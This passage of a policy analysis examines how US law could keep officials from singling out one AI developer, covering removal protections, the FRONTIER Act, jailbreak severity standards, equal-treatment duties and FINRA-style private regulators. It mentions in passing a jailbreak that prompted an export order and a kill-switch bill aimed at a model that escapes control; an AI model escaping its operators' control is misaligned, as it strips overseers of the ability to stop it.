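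How well a supermajority rule protects against dismissals depends heavily on its wording. Suppose a five-member commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to restrict a model. If the president fires the two opponents, the remaining three cannot restrict anything. But if the law requires two-thirds of the members in office, the same dismissals give the president full control, because the remaining three can restrict a model by themselves. Under the four-vote rule, the president could still nominate friendly candidates from the other party, but the Senate would have to confirm them.

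A supermajority rule makes it harder for an agency to act. If a restriction takes four votes, the president's three allies can protect a favoured developer by voting no, and if a licence takes four votes, they can punish a critic in the same way. So the rule works against retaliation but not favouritism where companies may release models unless the agency objects, and the reverse is true where they need permission first.

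An agency without a quorum also cannot act in an emergency. Mexico's transparency regulator went months without a quorum, and a dangerous AI model could spread widely in that time. Congress could let the chair act alone for a few weeks, but even a short restriction can cause serious disruption, as the June export order did.

Required procedures seem to me the most useful of these tools against retaliation. They apply no matter who runs the agency, and they produce a record that a court can examine. Anthropic won in California partly because officials had skipped required steps. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned generally applicable procedural rules, so they are also fairly secure legally.

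Congress should narrow an agency's powers at the start, because leaving a power out of a new AI law is much easier than removing it later. Gorsuch points out that Congress can delegate a power by simple majority but may need two-thirds of both houses to take it back, since a president who has the power will probably veto the attempt. The procurement and export powers that the government used against Anthropic in 2026 are already law.

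### Lower-ranking officials and civil servants

*Slaughter* concerned the heads of an agency and did not decide whether Congress can still protect ordinary civil servants or "inferior officers", who work under someone other than the president, from dismissal. In 1886, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of officers appointed by department heads, and that precedent still stands. But the government accepted during the *Slaughter* argument that its reasoning extends to inferior officers.

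The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects litigants to argue that the president's removal power now extends to these employees too. Columbia University law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was exceptionally broad, though other precedents protect federal workers.

This uncertainty matters for AI testing because the people who examine models are rarely agency heads. Before *Slaughter*, the Court recognised an exception for inferior officers with limited duties and no authority over policy or administration. A chief evaluator who measured what models can do, and left decisions about them to others, would fit that description better than an official who granted licences. Congress could let a cabinet secretary appoint the evaluator but allow dismissal only for misconduct. It is unclear whether today's Court would accept this arrangement.

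A president can also weaken civil service protection without winning a new court case. The usual legal limits on dismissal don't apply to certain jobs that involve making or advocating policy. According to Gorsuch, a 2026 rule extended this exemption to "tens of thousands" more positions. If AI evaluators are in those positions, a manager could dismiss them far more easily over an unwelcome result.

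### Where the pending proposals put authority

The main federal proposals would not create a classic independent agency. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. This official would write safety rules and license private organisations to assess the largest developers. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote.

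The secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need their agreement. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding of risk.

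These powers come with real safeguards, much stronger than those Anthropic got under the June export order. Each order would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the restriction. The developer could demand a hearing, see the information behind the order and require the secretary to justify it. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days.

However, the hearing would take place inside the Commerce Department, before the secretary or someone the secretary chose. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. It is unclear whether that would help a developer that accepted the law but argued that the secretary was using it to retaliate. A secretary could restrict a model for more than twice as long as the June export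 controls lasted, let the order lapse and perhaps never have to defend it in court. A developer that ignored the order could be fined up to $10 million a day.

The bill's best protection against retaliation is a clause that makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an official who tried another route, which would make it harder for a president to get around limits on one power by using another. But whether the clause applies depends on the official's reason for acting. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic as an unreliable supplier, and the June letter cited use by foreign military intelligence. If officials gave such reasons again, they could argue that the clause did not apply, and the developer would have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part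 of their real reason.

None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, and lists no further action as of early September. On September 17, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again.

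The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Mollenkamp, reporting for CQ-Roll Call, described a 269-page text that would override state laws on AI development for three years. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the July bill turns one part of that draft into formal legislation. Its override of state laws is narrower, covering transparency, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risks, but has no three-year limit.

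Blumenthal and Hawley have also moved away from their 2023 idea of an independent body. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that their later bill would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release. The president can dismiss the energy secretary at any time, so mandatory testing there would give the White House more control over developers than today's voluntary testing does.

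OpenAI has favoured a federal framework built on CAISI, now CAISSI. The centre already has staff and agreements with the main developers, so building on it would be quicker than starting a new agency. But the centre has no legal independence, and the Commerce Department could replace its director as abruptly as it did in April.

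## Which rules make it harder to single out one developer?

No single rule can stop an official who wants to hurt one AI developer, but several rules together can slow the official down and leave evidence for a court. The most useful is probably a duty to examine comparable models before restricting one, because officials would then have to apply the equal-treatment test themselves. Congress could impose most of these rules even on an agency the president controls. But the rules bind only the agency they cover, and in 2026 neither the Pentagon nor the export control officials needed an adverse test result to act against Anthropic.

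### Duties that depend on the model

The June export order was a private letter to one company about two of its models. If legal duties depend on what a model is or can do, an official cannot start by choosing a company. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory outside testing for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The government could block a model only for unacceptable risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026).

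Computing power is a rough guide to danger, but a developer can calculate it before training starts and an auditor can check the figure. A capability threshold tracks danger more closely, but somebody has to run a test and interpret it, which gives officials discretion again. The president's June 2 order used a capability threshold set by classified benchmarking, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. The threshold applies to every developer, but only officials can check whether they have applied it evenly.

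An official can also evade this rule by drafting a general threshold that only one company meets. Every extra condition makes this easier. For example, three yes-or-no conditions on computing power, revenue and research spending can sort companies into eight groups, enough to put each of five developers in its own group. Congress could require the agency to publish which existing models any new threshold would cover. The main drawback of a general trigger is that some harmless models will have to be tested, while a dangerous model from a small company may go untested.

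Export law already allows something similar. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a control in a holding category of the export rules once it has identified the technical features that concern it. The control would apply to any model with those features, whoever developed it.

### Published criteria

Published criteria make it harder for an agency to invent a failure after the event, because a developer can't show that the standard changed if it was secret. In June, there was no agreed standard for the kind of problem that led to the export order. Anthropic complained afterwards that companies and governments had no common way to judge the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards.

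Anthropic has since started drafting a standard for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets the user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily other people could find the technique. The first criterion would have mattered most in June, because Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic has an interest in how the standard turns out because it has just been in a dispute with the government, although Amazon, which reported the problem, is also involved.

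Vague criteria, such as "unacceptable risk", give little protection, and even precise criteria will need frequent revision. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, that benchmarks soon become too easy, and that nobody reports the uncertainty in the results. Each revision gives officials a chance to target a particular company. They would have fewer chances if new criteria applied only to models submitted after the criteria were published, except in emergencies.

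Publishing criteria also helps attackers, as well as developers who want to train a model to pass. To address this, Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want these levels fixed before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more without a set limit. The White House has so far disclosed much less. In August, officials discussed the new testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, but the standards remained classified, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

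### Written reasons and deadlines

Written reasons make it harder for officials to change their justification later. In the California case, the government's lawyers moved from one security risk to another, and the judge could see this by comparing their arguments with a memo. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes putting the burden of proof on the government, so that no restriction could continue without a written determination and an independently validated finding.

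A careful official can still write a neutral memo that hides the real motive. The law should therefore require officials to record facts that are hard to fake, such as the evidence, who supplied it, the milder measures they considered and why they rejected them. Because this takes time, officials could issue an order immediately in an emergency and give their full reasons a few days later.

An agency can also hurt a company by delaying a decision. A deadline prevents this only if the law sets a consequence for missing it. Asterisk cites the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that would let employees go to federal court if the Labor Department had not decided their retaliation complaints within 180 days. A hostile department could still issue a badly reasoned decision just before the deadline, but a court could then review it.

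For a model awaiting release, 180 days is much too long, and the choice of default is harder. If the developer may release the model once the deadline passes, officials can't punish the developer by delaying. But an understaffed agency could then miss the deadline on a dangerous model, and Rasser puts the staff of CAISI, the government's testing centre, at roughly 30. An agency could also help a favoured company by letting the deadline pass, without having to defend a lenient decision. Keeping the model off the market until officials approve it is safer if the model is dangerous, but it lets them punish the developer by delaying approval.

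A restriction already in force should lapse if officials miss their deadline for justifying it, as Rasser proposes. Renewing it should require a fresh finding of risk, as renewing a final order would under the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier models. For new models, a reasonable compromise would be to allow a limited release if the agency misses its first deadline and a full release if it misses a second. The agency should have to publish every deadline it misses, so that outsiders can see whose models were released without a decision. It should also be allowed to pause a deadline only once to ask for more information, since otherwise it could keep pausing indefinitely.

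### Separating testers from buyers and enforcers

An official arguing with a company should not also assess how dangerous the company is. In the Pentagon dispute, Emil Michael did both. The June order shows a less obvious version of the problem. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the models' risks. Asked whether the bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

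The bureau and CAISI are separate bodies, but both are part of the Commerce Department under Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the order. The National Security Agency decides which models are "covered", and it is part of the Defense Department, which has been fighting Anthropic in court since March. None of this proves that anyone altered a test result, but a developer in a dispute with a department will not be reassured by results from that department's own testers.

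Under complete separation, testers have no authority, and their warnings may be ignored. Rasser argues that a government that has testers but lacks suitable legal powers will use tools designed for something else, and that a government that has the powers but lacks credible testers will impose restrictions that no finding supports. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how closely to connect testing to legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's proposal would let the government do so.

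Congress could deny testers the power to restrict a model but require a finding from them before anyone else could restrict one on technical grounds. Politicians would then have a strong reason to pressure the testers. An informal reporting line to the White House would make that pressure easy to apply. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes such a line at the renamed CAISSI.

### Recording contacts

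A public log of contacts would make private pressure riskier. At the July hearing, Kessler said the export order "wasn't based on a phone call", but would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. A log would have shown whether there was a call, though not how much it influenced the decision.

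Rasser complains that outcomes now depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". The log would therefore need to include companies' contacts with cabinet members about another company's model, as well as politicians' contacts with testers. The Administrative Procedure Act requires officials in formal hearings to put improper private contacts about a case on the public record, but the export bureau issues its letters without such a hearing.

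People can avoid a log by using an intermediary or a private phone, and a log does not address officials who act on a guess about what a politician wants. It could also discourage useful warnings. Amazon, which Rasser treats as a competitor of Anthropic, is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, so it had reasons to avoid a public quarrel. It might have stayed silent if it had known that its report would appear in a log the next day. Officials could give the developer the technical evidence immediately and publish the source's name several months later.

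### Past employers

In April, the Commerce Department replaced Collin Burns almost immediately after choosing Burns to run CAISI. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that this happened after the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic. If so, Burns lost the job because of a past employer, although conflict-of-interest rules could have addressed the problem less severely. A director can sell any shares in a former employer and stay out of cases involving it for a fixed period, such as two years. The same rule should apply whichever developer the director came from.

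This would have caused some difficulty, because a deputy would have had to handle both of Burns's former employers, Anthropic and OpenAI, including the most contentious cases of the summer. The rule also would not stop a director from being hard on a former employer's rivals.

A ban on people from the industry would be worse, because there are few other candidates. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the expertise needed to test frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies. They also want rules that discourage testers from treating the work as a step towards a job at a developer. Rasser similarly recommends a cooling-off period. But a long one could deter good candidates, who can earn more in industry.

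Conflict rules are easy to evade for the most senior posts. A president who can choose and dismiss the director can reject someone for having worked at Anthropic and give another reason, or none. The rules protect junior staff more, because a court may still be able to review their dismissal.

### Staggered terms

Staggered terms are meant to stop a new president from replacing a whole board at once. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) cites the Federal Reserve's 14-year terms as such a protection. How well staggered terms work depends on the number of seats and the length of the terms. The figures below assume that terms expire at equal intervals and everyone serves a full term.

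| | Seven seats, 14-year terms | Five seats, seven-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| Time between vacancies | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| Vacancies in four years | 2 | About 3 |
| Seats needed for a majority | 4 | 3 |
| Longest wait for a majority | 8 years | 4.2 years |

On the larger board, a president fills two seats in one term and may need two full terms to fill a majority. On the smaller one, which has the same structure as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), about three of the five seats fall vacant in four years, so a president can usually appoint a majority in one term. A president who inherits sympathetic members needs fewer vacancies to get a friendly majority on either board.

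Early resignations shorten these times. If members of the larger board left after seven years on average, a seat would open every year, and a president could fill four in one term. The law can limit a replacement to the rest of the previous member's term, which keeps the schedule intact, but the president still chooses the replacement.

If the president can dismiss members at will, neither calculation matters, because every seat can fall vacant on the first day. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, staggered terms would do little to protect an ordinary regulator. They could still help a body whose members keep some protection from dismissal, as a testing office under Congress might. Long terms also have a particular drawback in AI, because the field can change greatly during one term. Someone appointed for 14 years in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, would have served until 2026.

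### Stable funding

Politicians who control a yearly budget can punish testers for an unwelcome result. Caputo notes that the Federal Reserve avoids this because it is funded by interest on the government securities it holds. A testing agency has no comparable income. Rasser puts CAISI's total funding since 2024 at about $30 million and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year. Congress could provide money for several years at a time, although a later Congress could cancel it.

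Rasser prefers public money to industry fees. Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing tools but not for defining what counts as safe. They would also cover funding and model access in the same multi-year agreements, so a company could not quietly withdraw either.

Gifts, such as the computing power that Anthropic promised the government after the export order, are a less visible problem. A tester that depends on gifts has a reason to keep its donors happy, and fear of retaliation gives companies a reason to donate. Stable funding reduces both problems, but it helps developers only indirectly, by protecting the tester from politicians. A well-funded agency under a hostile director could do a company more harm than a poorly funded one.

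### Treating similar models alike

A rule could require officials, before restricting a model, to run the same test on the most similar models from other developers, and then either impose the same restriction on them or explain the difference. Officials did not do this publicly in June. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. A bipartisan group of House members demanded to know whether rival companies should expect the same treatment, according to Duncan (2026). According to Just Security, the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps that would resolve it, and how likely other models were to have similar weaknesses.

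An official can evade the duty by defining "similar" narrowly, since no two models are identical. Some differences are real, such as the more capable model behind Fable 5's safeguards. The testers should choose the models for comparison because they have less at stake than the official who wants the restriction. In an emergency, they could make the comparison in the days after the order.

The government can satisfy an equal-treatment rule by treating every developer harshly. Anthropic predicted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the standard behind the June order would essentially halt all new releases if the government applied it to everyone. That would be a serious harm, but an official who must restrict five companies to hurt one will meet far more opposition, including from companies that the president likes.

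The duty should also cover favours. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical in which, shortly before an election, the government secretly accepts the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model. The think tank is a frequent critic of the administration, but no public rule would currently reveal such an arrangement.

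### Why counting cases proves little

Outsiders might hope to detect unequal treatment from the number of measures against each company. Suppose that five developers are equally exposed to government action, and that the government takes three adverse actions independently of one another. The chance that all three fall on one company named in advance is

(1/5)³ = 1/125, or 0.8%

That would be fairly strong evidence of bias if the company had been chosen beforehand. But people often choose the company after seeing what happened, and the chance that all three fall on the same company, whichever it is, is five times as high, at 4%.

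Exposure is also rarely equal. A company that releases the most capable models and sells heavily to the military gives officials more occasions to act. If half of all actions would fall on that company anyway, the chance of three in a row is one in eight, and seven in a row would be about as surprising as three were under equal exposure. The actions also may not be independent, because an agency that has lost trust in a company may pass on its concerns. If the first action leads to the other two, then even with five equally exposed companies, all three will fall on the company named in advance one time in five.

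The events of 2026 provide even weaker statistical evidence. Anthropic received two of the three actions, if one counts the Pentagon's designation, the export order and the request to OpenAI. With five equally exposed companies, a company named in advance would have about a 10% chance of receiving at least two, and the chance that some company would is 52%. Critics could fairly have named Anthropic in advance only after the March dispute. Two of the three actions came later, and the chance that at least one of those would fall on Anthropic is 36%.

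These calculations mean that evidence of retaliation has to come from documents and from comparisons between models, which the rules on written reasons and equal treatment would provide. The calculations don't rule out retaliation by the government.

### Replaying the June export order

If Congress had passed all these rules before June 2026 and applied them to export controls on AI models, Amazon's report to the Treasury Secretary would have been logged, and Anthropic would have received the technical evidence in writing. The testers would then have had 72 hours for an emergency review, under Rasser's timetable. That is too short to examine a frontier model from scratch, but Rasser argues that it is long enough to check one specific claim against results the testers already hold. If the 72 hours had started when Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on Friday, June 12, the answer would have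 been due on Monday evening.

If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the review would have found that other public models could do the same things. On Rasser's scale, the remedy for a narrow jailbreak is a patch and monitoring, so both models would probably have stayed online while Anthropic trained its new filter.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave a different account from the government's side. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If the testers had agreed about the danger, they could have supported a temporary restriction, and customers might have lost Fable 5 anyway. The rules could not have guaranteed Anthropic a better result, but a third party would have issued a finding within three days.

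A requirement to give reasons for rejecting milder measures would probably have led to a narrower restriction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, but did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Under such a requirement, an official would have struggled to justify a worldwide restriction that even cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to fix the problem. But any order that depended on users' nationality could still have forced a general shutdown, because Anthropic could not check their nationality.

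Some of the rules would have made no difference in June. The government lifted its controls after 18 days, before Rasser's 30-day deadline for a full written determination and the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on a provisional order. The bill would also give developers notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Officials would almost certainly have invoked that exception in June.

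Wider consultation might not have helped Anthropic either. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that a letter of this kind doesn't need their formal approval. Requiring their approval would have given all three a chance to object, though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

A court would probably still have been too slow. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, filed the first lawsuit on June 23, and the controls ended a week later. Written reasons would have given Legion something more specific to challenge. They would also help in future cases where a customer is willing to sue but the developer is afraid to.

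### Powers held elsewhere

The replay assumed that Congress had extended the rules to export controls. If the rules had covered only the testing agency, Lutnick could still have sent the same letter. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay out of the voluntary process in the June 2 order. Reforming only the tests would therefore leave companies that decline to take part under threat of export controls.

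A procurement office can also drop a developer, and the FTC can open an investigation or oppose a merger. Immigration officials could delay visas for the company's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warned that even an export control limited to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would shut out employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents and make it very hard to recruit from abroad. Visa delays could do similar damage without officials having to mention a model.

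Congress may also add new powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill, would require frontier developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models in a catastrophic emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. This is a sensible precaution against a model that escapes control, but it would also make a shutdown order easier to carry out, whatever the official's reason for issuing it.

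The earlier example of a company deciding whether to disclose a weakness shows why partial protection achieves so little. The company faced a 5% chance of losing $2 billion, so it withheld any disclosure worth less than $100 million to it. Suppose that loss would have come from a hostile test result, and new rules make such a result impossible. If officials can still cause a $1.5 billion loss through procurement or export controls, and are just as likely to try, the threshold falls only to $75 million, and the company would still withhold a warning worth $40 million to it.

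One approach protects developers no matter which agency acts against them. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto for any government restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used". These safeguards would cover an export letter, but not a cancelled contract, an antitrust investigation or a refused visa, because none of these restricts a model.

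Congress could go further and require every federal agency to report adverse actions against frontier developers, with reasons, to an office such as the GAO, which audits for Congress. This would give a few very rich companies a protection that ordinary contractors lack, and it might discourage officials from opening justified investigations. It would also miss pressure applied through delay, such as leaving a visa application unopened, because the agency would have no decision to report.

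## Would a private or industry-funded regulator be safer?

A private regulator would be safer in one important respect, because the president could not dismiss its board. But the Constitution requires a government agency to supervise any private body that makes binding rules, and the president controls that agency. A private regulator can also give a developer's rivals power over that developer. Private testers who only measure models avoid some of these problems, though officials can ignore or discredit them.

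### How FINRA works

Most of the 2026 proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that regulates American brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), meaning it writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Mark Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains that brokerage firms must join to trade securities. More than 3,000 belong, and industry fees pay for a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

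The SEC must approve any substantial new rule, which often takes a few months, including time for public comment. Minor changes take effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA says its board has 22 members: ten from the industry, eleven from the public and the chief executive. A public member must have no material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory organization. The board appoints the public members from a list drawn up by its nominating committee. Neither the president nor the SEC chooses them, which is FINRA's most attractive feature for anyone worried about political retaliation.

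### The proposals of 2026

Thomas, then a law student, proposed an AI version in April. In June, Google published a framework with the same structure, which it called a "FARO". The FARO would also cover foreign models. In the long run, each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

On July 14, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan for a standards body. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. The industry would fund the body, and a board of independent technical experts would review the models.

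Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would answer to the SEC (carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reportedly reviewing the plan, which would let AI companies and Wall Street firms help set safety standards. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator, which tests it would require and what the SEC would do.

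The administration then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization for the most advanced developers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The administration had not issued the order by late November. In September, an unnamed White House official put the responsibility on the companies, saying "they haven't agreed on anything", according to Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026).

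An executive order would be a weak foundation because the president who signs it can revoke it at any time. Thomas thinks only Congress can make membership compulsory, make the rules binding and exempt the companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety. Until it does, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary body, and that agencies buy only from developers that follow its standards. This would be quick, but it relies on tools used in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, when officials threatened the company with the same act before excluding it from defence work.

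### Thomas's design

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed plan. Membership would be compulsory for any American company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The supervisor would update this threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it to their own advantage. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

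The supervisor would be an expanded version of CAISI, the government's testing centre, and would remain in the Commerce Department. Thomas argues that since *Trump v. Slaughter* every possible supervisor is open to political control, so the private body's board has to provide the protection. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Developers would elect the industry members, and independent members would outnumber them by two or three.

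A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates for the independent seats. A candidate would need the support of most industry members and most sitting independent members, and the supervisor could then veto the choice. This should keep out anyone either side considers hostile. But any of the three could also leave a seat empty by blocking candidates, and the experience of Mexico's regulators shows how much harm empty seats can do.

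The body's technical staff would draft rules. The supervisor could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Separate enforcement staff would audit developers and test models, including those a company uses only internally. They would try to settle disputes by getting problems fixed. If that failed, a developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court.

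A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body. The law would set upper and lower limits on the charge as a percentage of spending on computing. This would make the body less dependent on any one developer, but would not fully separate it from them, because Google both sells computing power and develops frontier models, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Thomas expects good AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year each, which a government pay scale would not allow.

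### Why the government must keep control

The private nondelegation doctrine limits how much public power Congress can give to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers help set working hours and wages for the whole industry, objecting that those with this power might have interests opposed to their competitors'. Courts allow private bodies to help a government agency if the agency makes the final decisions. In 2025, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme that a private company helps to run, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the decisions.

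FINRA has already faced this limit. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court in Washington held at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the expulsion. For many brokers, expulsion means going out of business. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would have similar power, so the government would probably have to review its most serious decisions before they took effect.

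Government supervision of a private regulator protects a developer from its rivals but gives politicians another way to interfere. An essay from the Cato Institute argues that a loosely supervised private body wields public power without enough accountability, while a tightly supervised one gradually becomes part of the government. Securities regulation moved toward tighter supervision. In the 1930s, the SEC's chairman compared its power over the exchanges to a shotgun behind the door that he hoped never to use. Congress greatly expanded that power in 1975.

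In November 2026, the SEC continued this trend by proposing to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a huge database of securities trades, from 29 exchanges and associations. Congress, rather than the industry, would fund it, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). An AI regulator that started with its own money and testing data could lose both in the same way.

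Thomas's supervisor would have several powers that a president could misuse.

| Supervisor's power | Possible misuse | Limit in Thomas's design |
|---|---|---|
| Approving and editing rules | Demanding a rule that only one developer would fail | Limits on subject matter, public comment, written reasons and court review |
| Vetoing board candidates | Rejecting candidates until an obedient one appears | None stated |
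| Approving the budget | Cutting funds after an unwelcome finding | A legal minimum for the charge on computing |
| Hearing appeals | Clearing an ally or upholding a weak case against a critic | Further appeal to a federal court |
| Enforcing the rules directly | Suspending a critic's model after the private body has cleared it | None specific to this power |

The supervisor's direct enforcement is the biggest weakness. Thomas expects the private body to handle inspections and lighter penalties, while the supervisor concentrates on large fines and suspending models already in use. The most damaging penalties would therefore stay with an agency the president controls. The private body's findings would still help a developer, who could show a judge that independent testers had found no violation. Congress could go further and forbid the supervisor to suspend a model unless the private body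 had found a violation, with an exception of a few days for emergencies.

Courts may eventually take some of these cases away from both bodies. In June 2026, a federal appeals court upheld FINRA's authority over a firm's owner but raised doubts about deciding such cases without a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). If regulators had to seek fines before a jury, the result would be harder for a president to influence, but each case would take longer.

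### The audit regulator's changing boards

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) shows how little private status can protect a regulator. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. It is legally a private non-profit corporation funded by fees from listed companies and brokers, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget.

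The original law let the SEC dismiss a board member only for good cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down that protection by five votes to four. The Court assumed that the SEC's own commissioners were also protected from dismissal, and held that two layers of protection left the president with too little control. The SEC can now dismiss board members at will.

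The SEC has replaced leaders of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after each of the last three changes of president. In December 2017, the SEC under Jay Clayton, who now leads the White House's AI task force, named five new members at once. In June 2021, under President Biden's chairman, it dismissed the board's head and invited applications for all five seats. In July 2025, the next SEC chairman asked the Biden-era head to resign, and she did.

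The SEC had reasons besides politics for these changes. By 2017, for example, some terms had run out, and PCAOB staff had leaked confidential inspection plans to the accounting firm KPMG. The changes also aren't evidence that any board singled out one audit firm for punishment. But each administration still chose the regulator's leaders, despite its private status and industry funding.

FINRA has avoided this because its board chooses its own public members, and Thomas's design mostly follows FINRA. Published accounts of Bessent's plan do not say who would choose the board. If Congress let the SEC appoint the board, the new body would resemble the PCAOB, and a president who can dismiss SEC commissioners could change its leadership through them.

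### Rivals with votes

Private control can replace retaliation by politicians with retaliation by competitors. In 1996, for example, the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had failed to police the Nasdaq stock market properly, and that the dealers who set prices there had too much influence over NASD. It also found that NASD had been especially zealous in pursuing small firms whose rapid trading cost those dealers money.

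The SEC responded in part by requiring public representation on the association's board. On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked to reverse its public majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). Industry members would outnumber public members by one or two on a board of 13 to 20. At the smallest size, seven industry members would form a majority of the whole board. FINRA argues that the old conflict disappeared when it sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that SEC oversight and independent hearings would still protect the public. The SEC has not yet decided.

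Thomas's independent majority is a much better safeguard. On a 13-member board with five industry members and eight independents, the industry members would need two independent votes to pass anything. But Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members slowly acquire conflicts of interest. An independent member who hopes for a job at a large developer may vote with the industry long before taking it.

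Elections could also leave an unpopular developer without an ally on the board. Suppose that 12 developers elect five industry members and that each developer can vote for one candidate per seat. Any seven that vote together can win all five seats. Congress could let each developer put all five of its votes on one candidate. Any three allies could then guarantee themselves a seat, but a developer with no allies could not.

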